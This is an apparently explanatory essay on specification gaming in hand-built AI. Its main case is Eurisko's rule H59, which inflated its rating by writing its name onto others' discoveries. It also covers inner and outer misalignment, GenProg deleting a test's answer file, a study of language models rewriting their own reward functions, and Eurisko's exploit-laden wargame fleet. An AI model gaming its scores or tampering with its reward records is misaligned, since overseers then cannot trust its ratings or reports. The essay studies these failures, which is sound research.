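# How hand-built AI systems game their own objectives: Eurisko and related cases

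## Hand-built AI, written objectives and the two kinds of misalignment

To build a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, engineers choose a score and a training method. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and those numbers are hard to interpret. A long-standing worry in AI safety is that this process could produce a system with a different goal from the one its makers had in mind. Older, hand-built AI seems free of this problem. The argument is that if people write every rule and the objective, the system can't have developed a goal of its own and should do what they built it to do.

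The usual counterexample is Eurisko, a discovery program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 and built with readable rules and a readable scoring scheme. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that one rule the program had generated rose almost to the top of the rating scale by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared.

Part of the argument is still clearly right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject, traces the danger of a learned goal to the fact that programmers do not specify it. Training arrives at whatever goal produced good results on the training tasks. A system built without training can't go wrong in this way, but it is less clear how many other ways there are, or whether a program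 that rewrites its own rules really counts as untrained.

### Three kinds of hand-built system

In symbolic AI, programmers represent a problem in readable terms, such as named concepts, logical statements and if-then rules, and write the procedures that work on these. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, received the 1975 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The citation credits them with helping to develop the idea of the computer as a manipulator of symbolic structures and not just a processor of numbers. Their award lecture was titled *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry: Symbols and Search*, and search matters here as much as symbols. Only some hand-built AI is a list of fixed instructions, though people often picture all of it that way.

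Search means generating many candidates (moves, plans, programs or rules) and keeping those that score best. The written objective is the score, test or formal condition that people explicitly put into the system, and a search uses it to select which candidates to keep. There are usually far too many candidates to try them all, so programs also use heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing what to try next or judging a result.

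Suppose a programmer wants a program to get through a maze. The simplest approach is to write a rule such as "keep the wall on your left". This is a fixed-rule system, which applies only what the programmer wrote. If the rule is bad, the program fails the same way every time, and a reader of the code can see why.

The programmer could instead write a score-searching system, which generates paths, measures each one and keeps the shortest that reaches the exit. Every line of its code is as readable as the wall-following rule, but nobody wrote the path it returns. If the programmer forgot to forbid squeezing diagonally between two touching corners, and such a squeeze shortens the route, the program will return a path that includes it.

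A self-revising system also searches over its own rules. It might hold heuristics for proposing paths, rate each by how often it has helped, and use some heuristics to rewrite others. Eurisko was a program of this kind. Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic could examine, alter or create other heuristics just as it could examine ideas in number theory, and he saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. After such a program has run for a while, people can still read every rule in it, but they didn't write them all. People who claim that hand-built AI is safe tend to conflate rules that people wrote with rules that people can read.

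### Optimizers and learned goals

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A planning program is an optimizer because it compares possible plans against an objective. The maze program that compares path lengths is also an optimizer, but the wall-following one is not. Hand-built AI contains many optimizers, which programmers put there on purpose.

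A training method is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's numbers for ones that improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training method the base optimizer and its score the base objective. The system that training finds often does no searching. An image classifier, they point out, can have a low error rate without optimizing for anything itself. But training can also find a network that runs its own search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The criterion it uses to choose between options is its mesa-objective, which is learned in the strict sense because training produced it and nobody wrote it down.

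On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer does its own job perfectly, two nested searches describe the arrangement:

θ_best = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's settings, π for a policy (a way of behaving), and E for an average over the tasks. The right-hand part is the network's own search, which picks the behaviour that scores highest on the mesa-objective, given the network's settings. The left-hand part is the training, which picks the settings whose resulting behaviour scores highest on the base objective. Training therefore acts on the mesa-objective only through behaviour, so two different mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on every training task get the same score.

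A system can be misaligned in two separate ways. Outer misalignment is a gap between the intended goal (what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not they wrote it down) and the objective used to select or train the system. Inner misalignment is a gap between that objective and the goal the resulting system pursues.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner gap with an agent that learns to get through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would produce the same scores in these mazes, so training does not distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the door-seeking agent goes to a blue door, while the red-seeking agent goes just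 as competently to the red objects. An agent might also get lost, but that would be a failure of skill rather than aim. The base objective correctly stated what the designers wanted, but the red-seeking agent learned a different objective. Many writers now call this sort of failure goal misgeneralization.

An agent that turned towards red by reflex, without comparing routes, could behave identically in this test but would not count as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would be hard to establish whether a given model was one, partly because neural networks are hard to interpret and partly because there is no general, precise definition of "optimizer". Older programs with readable code avoid the first problem, but the lack of a definition still applies to them.

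The definitions also do not require a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as an analogy: evolution selects organisms for genetic fitness, yet it produced humans, who pursue their own goals and sometimes decide not to have children. They offer the comparison mainly to explain the concepts and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. Still, if mutation and selection can serve as a base optimizer, perhaps a hand-written procedure that generates, rates and discards rules can too.

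The same paper also gives a reason to build by hand. If engineers write a search procedure into a system, a learned search adds less, so training may be less likely to produce a hidden one. The best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined a hand-coded tree search, which explores possible lines of play, with learned heuristics for judging them. A hand-coded search can still have the wrong objective, though.

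Writers have used "outer" and "inner" more loosely since 2019. *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter in an online series on brain-like AI, uses "specification gaming" as another name for outer failures and "goal misgeneralization" for inner ones. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. These definitions suit large language models. The 2019 definitions are more useful for a program like Eurisko because they depend on where the objective is and what is searching against it, and a person can check both in a readable program.

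### Specification gaming and score tampering

Specification gaming means satisfying the written objective without achieving the intended goal. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm earned it by flipping the red block over. They note that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer could easily leave out these requirements.

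*Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020) attributes gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. If that is right, gaming does not depend on learning. It requires a score that can be raised without doing the intended task, and a search strong enough to find a way to do so. Krakovna's earlier post, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), already included evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function alongside trained agents that game their reward. The public list that grew out of it, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has two entries for Eurisko, one for the rule that inserted its own name as the author of high-value items and one for the fleets the program designed for a wargame.

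In 2018 Krakovna called the category somewhat vague and reserved it for clear hacks, as opposed to solutions that are merely poor. Good but surprising solutions are also hard to classify. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and say that no objective method exists for telling the two sorts of solution apart. The difference is whether the specification matched what the designers wanted, and the designers may not have worked out what they wanted in advance.

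*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the category into two kinds of case that need different fixes. Sometimes the score is flawed, and the fix is to reward something else. In other cases the score is reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the system bypass the challenge, and the fix is to repair the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment jointly specify the task. The diagonal squeeze in the maze could fit either kind.

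Score tampering is specification gaming that changes the scoring process or its records instead of the thing being scored. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case involving GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving changes to it. The test compared the repaired program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a file, and GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume a system's actions cannot affect the specification of its task, but GenProg's designers had left the answer file where a candidate program could delete it.

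Trained systems do this too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, which they had not been trained to do. They did so less than 1% of the time in environments not used in training, and further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, such an artificial curriculum may not arise naturally.

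### From intended goal to selected component

In a system that searches, these ideas form a chain. People have an intended goal. They write an objective to stand for it. A search generates candidates and scores them against that objective, and it selects some component: a move, a plan, a repaired program, a rule. A failure can enter at each link. (A fixed-rule system has a shorter chain, from the goal straight to the rules, and the failure to look for there is a wrong rule.)

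Misalignment between the goal and the written objective arises when the objective leaves out part of the goal, such as the requirement that the red block stay the right way up. Misalignment between the objective and the search depends largely on what the candidates can change. A program that searches only over moves on a board can exploit a bad score but cannot alter it, whereas GenProg's candidates could delete files.

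The step from the search to the component it selects is easy to overlook, because in many programs little happens there. A chess move, for example, has no further effect on the program that chose it. But a rule that the search keeps for its past scores goes on acting in situations where nobody has tested it. In a self-revising system, it may also act on other rules and on the records the program uses to calculate that rule's next rating. Lenat had given Eurisko's rules full access to the program's code, including the code that rated them.

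## How Eurisko worked and how one of its rules took credit for others' discoveries

Lenat gave the rules that access because he wanted a program that could improve its own rules. His previous program could not, and he later blamed its decline on that.

### AM and the case for discovering heuristics

Lenat wrote the previous program, AM (Automated Mathematician), for his doctorate at Stanford and finished it in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality, union and intersection, and 243 heuristics for exploring them. It explored without an assigned problem, looking for examples of its concepts, altering and combining their definitions, and keeping the results that its heuristics rated as interesting.

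Johnson (1984) interviewed Lenat and reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that AM got from sets to the natural numbers, and from the union of sets to addition and then multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to study extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then stated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and the theorem that every number factors into primes in just one way. Both were already known, but nobody had put them into the program.

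After about 200 discoveries, AM's new concepts began to get worse. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, for example, and the share of concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat thought this happened because the heuristics suited sets, while the program was by then working on arithmetic. He added some new heuristics by hand, and the share rose slightly.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gave a reason for having a program find heuristics for each new field instead of relying on a person to add them. Builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, got their rules by questioning specialists, but many young fields had no specialists to question. AM worked in a cycle of gathering data, looking for patterns, testing hypotheses and defining new terms. Lenat added two occasional steps for Eurisko, in which the program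 would turn hindsight into new heuristics and, more rarely, change the format in which it stored its knowledge.

The obvious approach was to let heuristics work on each other, as they had worked on mathematical concepts in AM, but for years the results were terrible. Lenat eventually traced the trouble to the programming language, Lisp. AM defined each concept by a short piece of Lisp code that tested whether something was an example of it. For example, the test for a set of sets checked that the thing was a set and that all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Many mathematical ideas are short expressions in Lisp, so a small blind change to one often produced another, and Lenat concluded that AM's success looked rather like a fluke.

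The heuristics were written in Lisp, each with an "if" part and a "then" part that could be more than a page long. A blind change to a page of code usually breaks it. Over six years, Lenat split these parts into dozens of smaller ones, each with a set purpose, such as proposing a conjecture or adding a task. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same crude changes began to produce rules that worked. These changes could produce a rule that found new concepts, but they could also produce one that raised its own rating instead.

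### Units, ratings and tasks

Eurisko stored its knowledge in units, which were named records with labelled slots. It had units for mathematical operations, heuristics, Lisp functions and the slots themselves. For example, the unit for the slot IsA, which records what class a thing belongs to, had a Worth of 600. Its MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name, and another slot gave its creation date as 4 April 1979.

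Each unit's MyCreator slot named either the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had generated it. According to Johnson, these slots all contained Lenat's name at the start of a run, and as the program worked, more and more of them contained the names of heuristics. A rule could use these records to look up everything a certain heuristic had produced and check how it had turned out.

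Eurisko rated each unit from 0 to 1000. It kept two ratings for some units, because a concept can be useful to think about without being useful to own. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a wargame, began with 500 on both. Its Worth, the value of the gun on a ship, fell to 100 after many simulated battles in which armour stopped it. Its MyWorth, the value of the unit to the program, fell only to 400, after some attempts to draw analogies with other weapons led nowhere. Lenat lists several things that fed into MyWorth, including how little processor time the unit had wasted and how many changes to it had been fruitful, but gives no formula for combining them.

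Eurisko ran in three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for a few minutes to, rarely, days of computing. Each topic had an agenda, a list of proposed tasks ranked by priority, with reasons attached. The middle loop took a task from the agenda, and the inner loop chose heuristics to apply to it. At every level, the program selected something, executed it and then did what Lenat called a post-mortem. In the post-mortem for a task, it recorded how many rules had succeeded and how much time they had taken, and decided whether to put the task back on the agenda.

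Lenat had stored this loop as units too, so that the program could improve its own control code. He reports that these attempts always resulted in bugs.

Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 20 March 1981 shows how the agenda worked. The program's second task was to find examples of perfect squares, with a priority of 825. This required worked cases of squaring, and the program had none, so it suspended the task and added a new one to collect them. After collecting 200, it resumed the original task, now with a priority of 412, and found 200 perfect squares.

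Each of these tasks included a list of the rules responsible for it. The list for the perfect-squares task read "CreditTo H7", because heuristic H7 had proposed looking for examples. Eurisko relied on these lists of names for credit assignment, deciding which parts of a system deserve reward for a success.

The same log shows Eurisko applying heuristics to heuristics. A rule called H1 recommended making specialized versions of any action that was sometimes valuable but usually useless. The program applied H1 to itself, recorded that more than four-fifths of H1's results were trash, and began producing specialized versions of the rule. Most of the changes were trivial. One removed words from the rule's short description, and another changed a number that controlled when it printed messages. The program also altered ratings this way, making a variant of the unit for Worth by changing that unit's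 own rating from 300 to 272.

Eurisko already had some safeguards. In a log from nine days later, preserved in the SAILDART archive (1981), the program made a similar variant with a rating of 71, then flagged it for destruction because its defining slots matched those of an existing unit.

A rule's own code, not a separate part of the program, wrote the rule's name into the records, and the program accepted it. The 29 March log prints some of H1's code after a change to another part of it, and the code includes an instruction to write "CreditTo H1" on any task H1 added to the agenda.

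H1's code also set the priority of such a task by averaging H1's Worth with the Worth of the unit it was working on. The Worth of any conjecture H1 made depended partly on the same two numbers. A rule with an inflated rating would therefore get more computing time for its proposals and higher starting ratings for its conjectures.

### The rule that added its name

H59 was one of the first heuristics Eurisko generated, and its Worth quickly reached 999. Lenat writes that he and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but at first could not understand what it was doing so well. They monitored it as the program ran and found that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the discoverers.

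H59 tampered with its score by changing the list the program used to decide which rules to reward, rather than by writing 999 into its own slot. The ordinary rating procedure then worked as written and rewarded H59, even though a name on the list no longer meant that the rule had contributed.

Lenat doesn't give the size of the reward for each discovery, but an invented example shows how a list of names could produce such a rating. Suppose that every rule starts at 500, and that each success moves the Worth of every named discoverer a tenth of the way to 1000. After *n* successes a rule's Worth is

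W = 1000 − 500 × 0.9ⁿ

A rule's score rises to 550 after its first success and to 595 after its second. If the program makes 59 valuable conjectures, a rule that found 6 of them reaches about 734, while a rule that found none but added its name to all 59 reaches 999.

Sharing the credit would not help much. Suppose each conjecture has one real discoverer and one added name, and each credit raises a rule's score by only a twentieth of its remaining distance to 1000. The rule that added its name 59 times still reaches about 976, while the rule that earned its 6 successes reaches only about 632, a wider gap than with full credit.

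A better test would be to remove a rule and see which discoveries disappear, and removing H59 would eliminate none. But this test would take far more computation than reading a list of names, because the program would have to repeat much of its work for every rule it tested. Testing rules was already slow. Lenat observed that a heuristic took about ten times as much effort to test as an ordinary concept, because the program might need to generate and test a dozen concepts to see what the heuristic did.

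H59 also added its name only to conjectures that already had a high Worth, which could have helped it avoid deletion. According to the March 1981 logs, a rule that Lenat was editing on 20 March looked up the "creditors" of new units, picked out those whose products had never led to anything, and deleted a creditor if its Worth had fallen to 175 or less. A rule that added its name only to successes would have had an excellent record, without the many failures it would have shared by adding its name to everything.

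Lenat had to understand the rule and then stop others like it. Suppose he had added a check that credited a rule with a conjecture only if the rule had run before the conjecture appeared. The check would have been part of Eurisko's code, which Eurisko's rules could change. A later rule might disable the check, alter the log it used, or change the function that called it. A second check to guard the first would have had the same weakness. This could happen without any rule understanding what a safeguard is, as long as the program kept making changes and keeping those that got high ratings.

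Lenat describes this type of interference with the rating mechanism as particularly difficult to prevent. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify, but he doesn't say what it contained or how he protected it.

The change went against Lenat's design, which had no separate class of rules about rules. He kept that design for heuristics in general, but he had to separate the part that judged them.

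### Failures that were not tampering

Lenat reports several other rules that went wrong. The one people retell most often came, he says, from a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program. The rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and the program should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first the program eliminated, so the problem went away.

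H59 is usually mentioned alongside the self-deleting rule, but the two failed in different ways. H59 did no useful work despite its high rating, whereas the self-deleting rule worked as written but was too broad. Lenat was lucky that the rule removed itself before the program applied it to the other machine-made heuristics. Otherwise, the program could have lost everything it had learned about making discoveries.

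In a third case, the program handled a mistake well. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test for whether it really was. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND, and the program made a variant that used OR instead. The variant passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the slower test no more often and its quick test took about as long to run, so the change gained nothing.

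The program deleted the variant and generated a few heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in the "if" part of a heuristic, another forbade generalizing the quick test at all, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were likely to be too strict, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban on replacing AND with OR survived, along with a modified version of the ban on generalizing quick tests. The ratings worked here because they depended on what the variant did when it ran, and the variant could not change the records of its results.

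The Lisp experiments were messier. Lisp has two tests for whether things are the same. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures piece by piece, while EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. EQ is faster, but it can return false for two separate lists with identical contents. The program correctly conjectured from examples that EQ was a stricter version of EQUAL.

Eurisko had a general heuristic that if one function could often stand in for another and used fewer resources, it should replace the other wherever possible. From this it made a specific rule to use EQ instead of EQUAL to save time. Lenat calls the rule valid, and a programmer who knows when the substitution is safe would agree. But when Eurisko went through its own code making these substitutions, a few were improvements and most introduced bugs.

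The program found a similar shortcut for joining lists. APPEND copies the first list before attaching the second to it, whereas NCONC saves time by altering the first list itself, which can corrupt any other part of the program that still uses that list. The program then defined a class of functions that were fast but dangerous, which Lenat considered a useful concept for Lisp programmers. It also learned to overwrite a part of Lisp's basic data objects that programs should leave alone. This wrecked the environment it was running in, and Lenat found it hard to stop the program from doing it again.

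The substitution of EQ for EQUAL is closer to specification gaming than the H12 mistake is. The intended goal was a faster program that still gave right answers, but the general heuristic rewarded saving resources and required only that the replacement work "often". It did not cover the cases where the replacement failed, which matter in a large program. Even so, the program was following the criteria Lenat had given it, and no rule interfered with a rating.

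Johnson also mentions a mutant heuristic that did little except trigger itself repeatedly, which put the program into an endless loop. Eurisko kept statistics on how long its functions usually took, partly to catch such loops.

### How good is the evidence?

Lenat's account of H59 takes up one paragraph of a 38-page paper. He doesn't print the rule's code or say what the rule was before the program altered it. He also doesn't say when the episode happened or how many conjectures the rule added its name to. His phrase "this generic type" suggests there were other cases, but he doesn't describe any.

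In Johnson's version, the rule searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their MyCreator slots, whereas in Lenat's it acts when a new conjecture appears. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since the March 1981 logs show the program storing each conjecture as a unit with its own Worth. Johnson had interviewed Lenat and read the 1983 paper, so his account isn't independent evidence.

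The story of the self-deleting rule has also changed in retelling. In a passage on expert systems, which Kenyon reproduces on a personal website, Richard Forsyth writes that the rule was the first one the program erased. Lenat wrote only that it was one of the first. Forsyth also explains the rule by saying that the program had found human-made rules to be better than its own, while Lenat mentions only an experiment.

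A larger problem is how much of Eurisko's behaviour came from Lenat. The work on the wargame took 1,300 hours of computing, and he reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time. At that rate he would have reviewed them about a hundred times. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the program's tournament victory and Eurisko 40%.

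In mathematics, too, Lenat tidied up what the program found, for example by replacing a slow method of factoring numbers with a fast one. The log of 20 March shows that someone interrupted the program at the 118th task and opened two of its rules in an editor. So a high Worth in Eurisko did not always come from the program running on its own. Lenat does not suggest that he raised H59's rating himself, and his puzzlement about the rule would be odd if he had, but he also doesn't describe how often he intervened in the early runs.

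In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a critique of Lenat's earlier program, AM, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance. Working from the published descriptions, they found that the simple, uniform method Lenat claimed did not match his detailed account of the rules. They also found that some steps towards the famous discoveries looked as if he had written them specifically to produce them, which would mean AM had discovered less than it appeared to.

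Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. The "appear" in the title was a concession. They credited much of AM's success to the fit between Lisp and mathematics, as Lenat had done the year before, and asked where the meaning of AM's concepts resided. A reader who already knows about primes can see a piece of Lisp code that picks out numbers with two divisors as a discovery of prime numbers, but its meaning within AM is less clear.

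Lenat's thesis described AM's rules in informal English and pseudocode, and Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* attributes several of the critics' misunderstandings to this. This explanation may be fair to Lenat, but it supports the critics' main complaint, because readers could not check what the program did against such a loose description.

H59 has the same weakness, because Lenat published only an English summary of it. But the claim is much smaller than the claim that AM discovered arithmetic, which depends on a long chain of steps and an interpretation of the result. For H59, a reader only has to accept that Eurisko, which altered its own rules at random and let them write names into its credit records, once produced a rule that wrote its own name where it should not have.

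In a 1986 memo, *Discovery Systems*, Kenneth Haase at MIT described Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko that he had rethought from first principles. He characterized such programs as searches that keep rearranging the space they are searching, because every new concept changes what they can try next. He also made Cyrano record explicitly which concepts depended on which, for accountability. Cyrano is evidence that someone other than Lenat could build a program of this type and explain how it worked, but it does not confirm that a rule in Lenat's copy of Eurisko took credit for others' discoveries.

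### The recovered source code

For about forty years nobody else could check that copy. Lenat had guarded Eurisko's code closely, and he later said he had kept neither AM nor Eurisko. White_Flame describes how the code was found in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. In November 2023, three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame was discussing a page of the AM thesis on which Lenat invited readers to steal the program and listed the files they would need. Searching for those file names, which were more distinctive than "AM", led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory. A password had protected Lenat's area of the archive until he died.

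The area contained AM, Eurisko and files for the wargame. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of the AM files is much newer than the rest and that an older version may be needed to make the program work. Eurisko was easier to revive. In 2024 another enthusiast, seveno4, ran it with almost no changes on Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat had used. A public copy of Lenat's code now includes instructions for compiling and starting it.

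Nobody appears to have reported finding H59 in these files, or any other rule that adds its name to discoveries it did not make. The logs do support some of the story's background. Rules wrote their own names into the credit notes, and Worth affected both priorities and survival. The logs also show that the program swapped one rule's name for another's inside working code. On 20 March, in the part of H1 that made conjectures, it replaced "H1" with "H1-2", the name of one of H1's variants, in the line that calculated a conjecture's Worth. Conjectures by the altered rule would then take their ratings partly from H1-2. A similar change in a line that recorded discoverers could have listed the wrong rule.

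The name H59 may not help much in finding the rule. In the March logs, the program named new rules after their parents, as in H1-1 and H1-2, while rules such as H61, H62 and H63, which Lenat added by hand for the wargame, had plain numbers. H59 may come from an earlier version with a different naming scheme, or Lenat may have renamed it after it became interesting. He may also have deleted it as soon as he understood it.

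Running the program again and waiting for H59 to appear would not settle much either. Eurisko chose many of its changes at random, a new run would lack Lenat's interventions, and the surviving version may already include the protected code. A better experiment would be to find the code that assigns credit, leave it open to modification, and run the program many times without removing rules by hand. If rules that take credit for other rules' discoveries kept reaching the top, Lenat's account would no longer rest on his word alone, and researchers would learn how often this happens, which he never said.

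## Eurisko's winning fleets and Dantzig's diets: exploiting the rules of a task

Eurisko's best-known success came at a wargame tournament in San Mateo, California, on the Fourth of July weekend of 1981. Lenat entered a fleet that the program had helped design and won all six rounds. The fleet won under the game's published rules, partly by using features of them that the designers had not noticed. Unlike in the H59 case, none of Eurisko's own rules had interfered with a rating.

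### How Eurisko designed a fleet

The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, is part of the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, which then fights another player's fleet. More than a hundred pages of rules cover the costs of armour, engines, fuel, weapons and computers, and the trade-offs between them. Some rules apply to the fleet as a whole. For example, ships that can refuel and process fuel must hold at least 10% of the fleet's total fuel tonnage.

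Lenat thought the game suited Eurisko because most battles were tactically trivial, so the designs decided the result, and because there were far too many designs to test one by one. He counted about 50 choices for each ship, with around 10 options for each, which makes about 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. A fleet could include up to 100 different ships.

Lenat typed in 146 units describing weapons, types of damage, ships and battles, and gave the program a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge gun. Eurisko changed the number of ships, their size and their weapons, threw out any fleet that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes of computing. Lenat had written heuristics to end a battle early if one side was pulling ahead or nothing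 was changing.

After each battle, the program listed the differences between the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the program kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth somewhat, and tried a very different design.

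The changes were random at first, but patterns soon appeared. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and more armour, and the program used these patterns to limit its later changes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles. This is plausible, since Lenat's figure of 1,300 hours of computing would allow just under eight minutes a battle.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and says that neither he nor the program could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, and he saw the importance of the rest.

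### The 1981 fleet

Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, just under the limit of 100. According to a ship-by-ship list in Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), the 75 ships of the main type cost about 13 billion credits each and were built from hollowed-out asteroids, which made cheap hulls. A player who bought twenty ships could spend 50 billion on each. The main ships were slow and heavily armoured and relied on large numbers of small missile weapons. Most also carried a single laser only to absorb damage, because under the game's unrealistic damage rules a hit could be used up on a weapon the ship didn't need.

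Almost all the other players brought about twenty large ships with light armour, high agility and one enormous gun each. Lenat describes the typical battle against such a fleet:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |
| 5 | not stated | 0 |

The large ships were much better individually. In the first exchange, each sank 0.75 of a ship on average, while each of Eurisko's sank about 0.05. But the opponent lost a quarter of its fleet in that exchange, and Eurisko lost less than a sixth.

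Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on a Traveller players' forum, attributes the win to Lanchester's law. This is a simple model of combat in which a side's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Using the rates from the first exchange, the comparison is:

Eurisko: (5/96) × 96² = 480  
Opponent: (15/20) × 20² = 300

This formula squares the number of ships but not their quality, so Eurisko could win with much weaker ships. The law is only approximate here. It predicts that Eurisko would finish with about 59 ships, but Lenat's table shows only 46 left before the last exchange, perhaps because damage built up on ships that had survived earlier hits.

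Concentrating on numbers is a legitimate strategy, but other features of the fleet worked only because of how the rules were worded. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the largest power of ten strictly below its current size, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people to fight at full strength and gave them 101. The first crew hit left 100 people, so the ship could still fight at full strength. With a crew of 99 or 100, that hit would have left only 10. A second hit would still have reduced Eurisko's crew to 10.

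The list on Hobby Pages gives the main ship a crew of 131, so Lenat's numbers may be a simplified example. The trick works just as well with 131 because it also falls to 100.

Another discovery came from a bad fleet that happened to include a small, unarmoured and extremely agile ship. When everything else had been destroyed, the enemy fired at this ship round after round without hitting it. Eurisko turned this into a rule to include such a ship in every fleet. A more general rule then led Eurisko to search for something that could destroy one. It eventually found a slow ship with no armour, the largest possible guidance computer and a single giant accelerator. Players usually ignored that weapon because it did nothing to heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. An ordinary warship would have destroyed this slow ship quickly, so it was worth having only in case the opponent also had an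 unhittable ship.

The unhittable ship mattered because the 1981 rules let a player withdraw damaged ships from the front line and repair them. If Eurisko was losing, Lenat could leave the fast ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and effectively start the battle again. He could repeat this until Eurisko was ahead and then let the battle run to the end, so an opponent who couldn't hit the fast ship had no way to win.

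Lenat didn't need any of this until the final. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones gave up within two rounds of fire. His opponent in the final also had slow, heavily armoured ships with few large weapons, so numbers and armour alone might not have beaten them. Lenat explained the repair trick to this opponent, who did his own calculations and surrendered.

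That finalist had reached a similar, less extreme design without Eurisko, which is easy to forget when people describe Eurisko as finding what humans could not. Lenat's title of national champion also needs some qualification. Hobby Pages lists three national Trillion Credit Squadron events in 1981, with Lenat winning one and conventional fleets winning the other two. There was no play-off.

### The designers' own model

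According to Lenat, the game's designers had already built a detailed computer model to look for the best fleet using linear programming, and its results convinced them that this fleet would have about twenty very large ships. Linear programming finds the amounts of various things that give the highest or lowest total, subject to limits, when each thing's contribution is proportional to its amount. Doubling the armour, for example, has to double its contribution.

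The crew rule doesn't work like that, because the 101st crew member saves the ship from the first crew hit and the 102nd adds nothing. The value of an unhittable ship also depends on the opponent's fleet and on the repair rule. Lenat doesn't say what the designers' model included, so we can only guess that it left these things out. But the fleet it recommended lost badly in the actual game, so it must have left out something important. Twenty large ships may well have been the best fleet for the game the model described.

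The mistake was also hard to notice, because people have little reason to check what a calculation left out when its result agrees with common sense. Most players had arrived at nearly the same fleet by applying what they knew about real navies, and Lenat's starting fleet was similar.

Eurisko also searched a model, Lenat's simulation of the battles. The simulation was close enough to the real rules that Eurisko's fleet worked at the tournament in San Mateo. If Lenat had mistyped a damage table, the program could have built its whole fleet around the error, and he might not have found out until the tournament.

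### The second win and the stories about it

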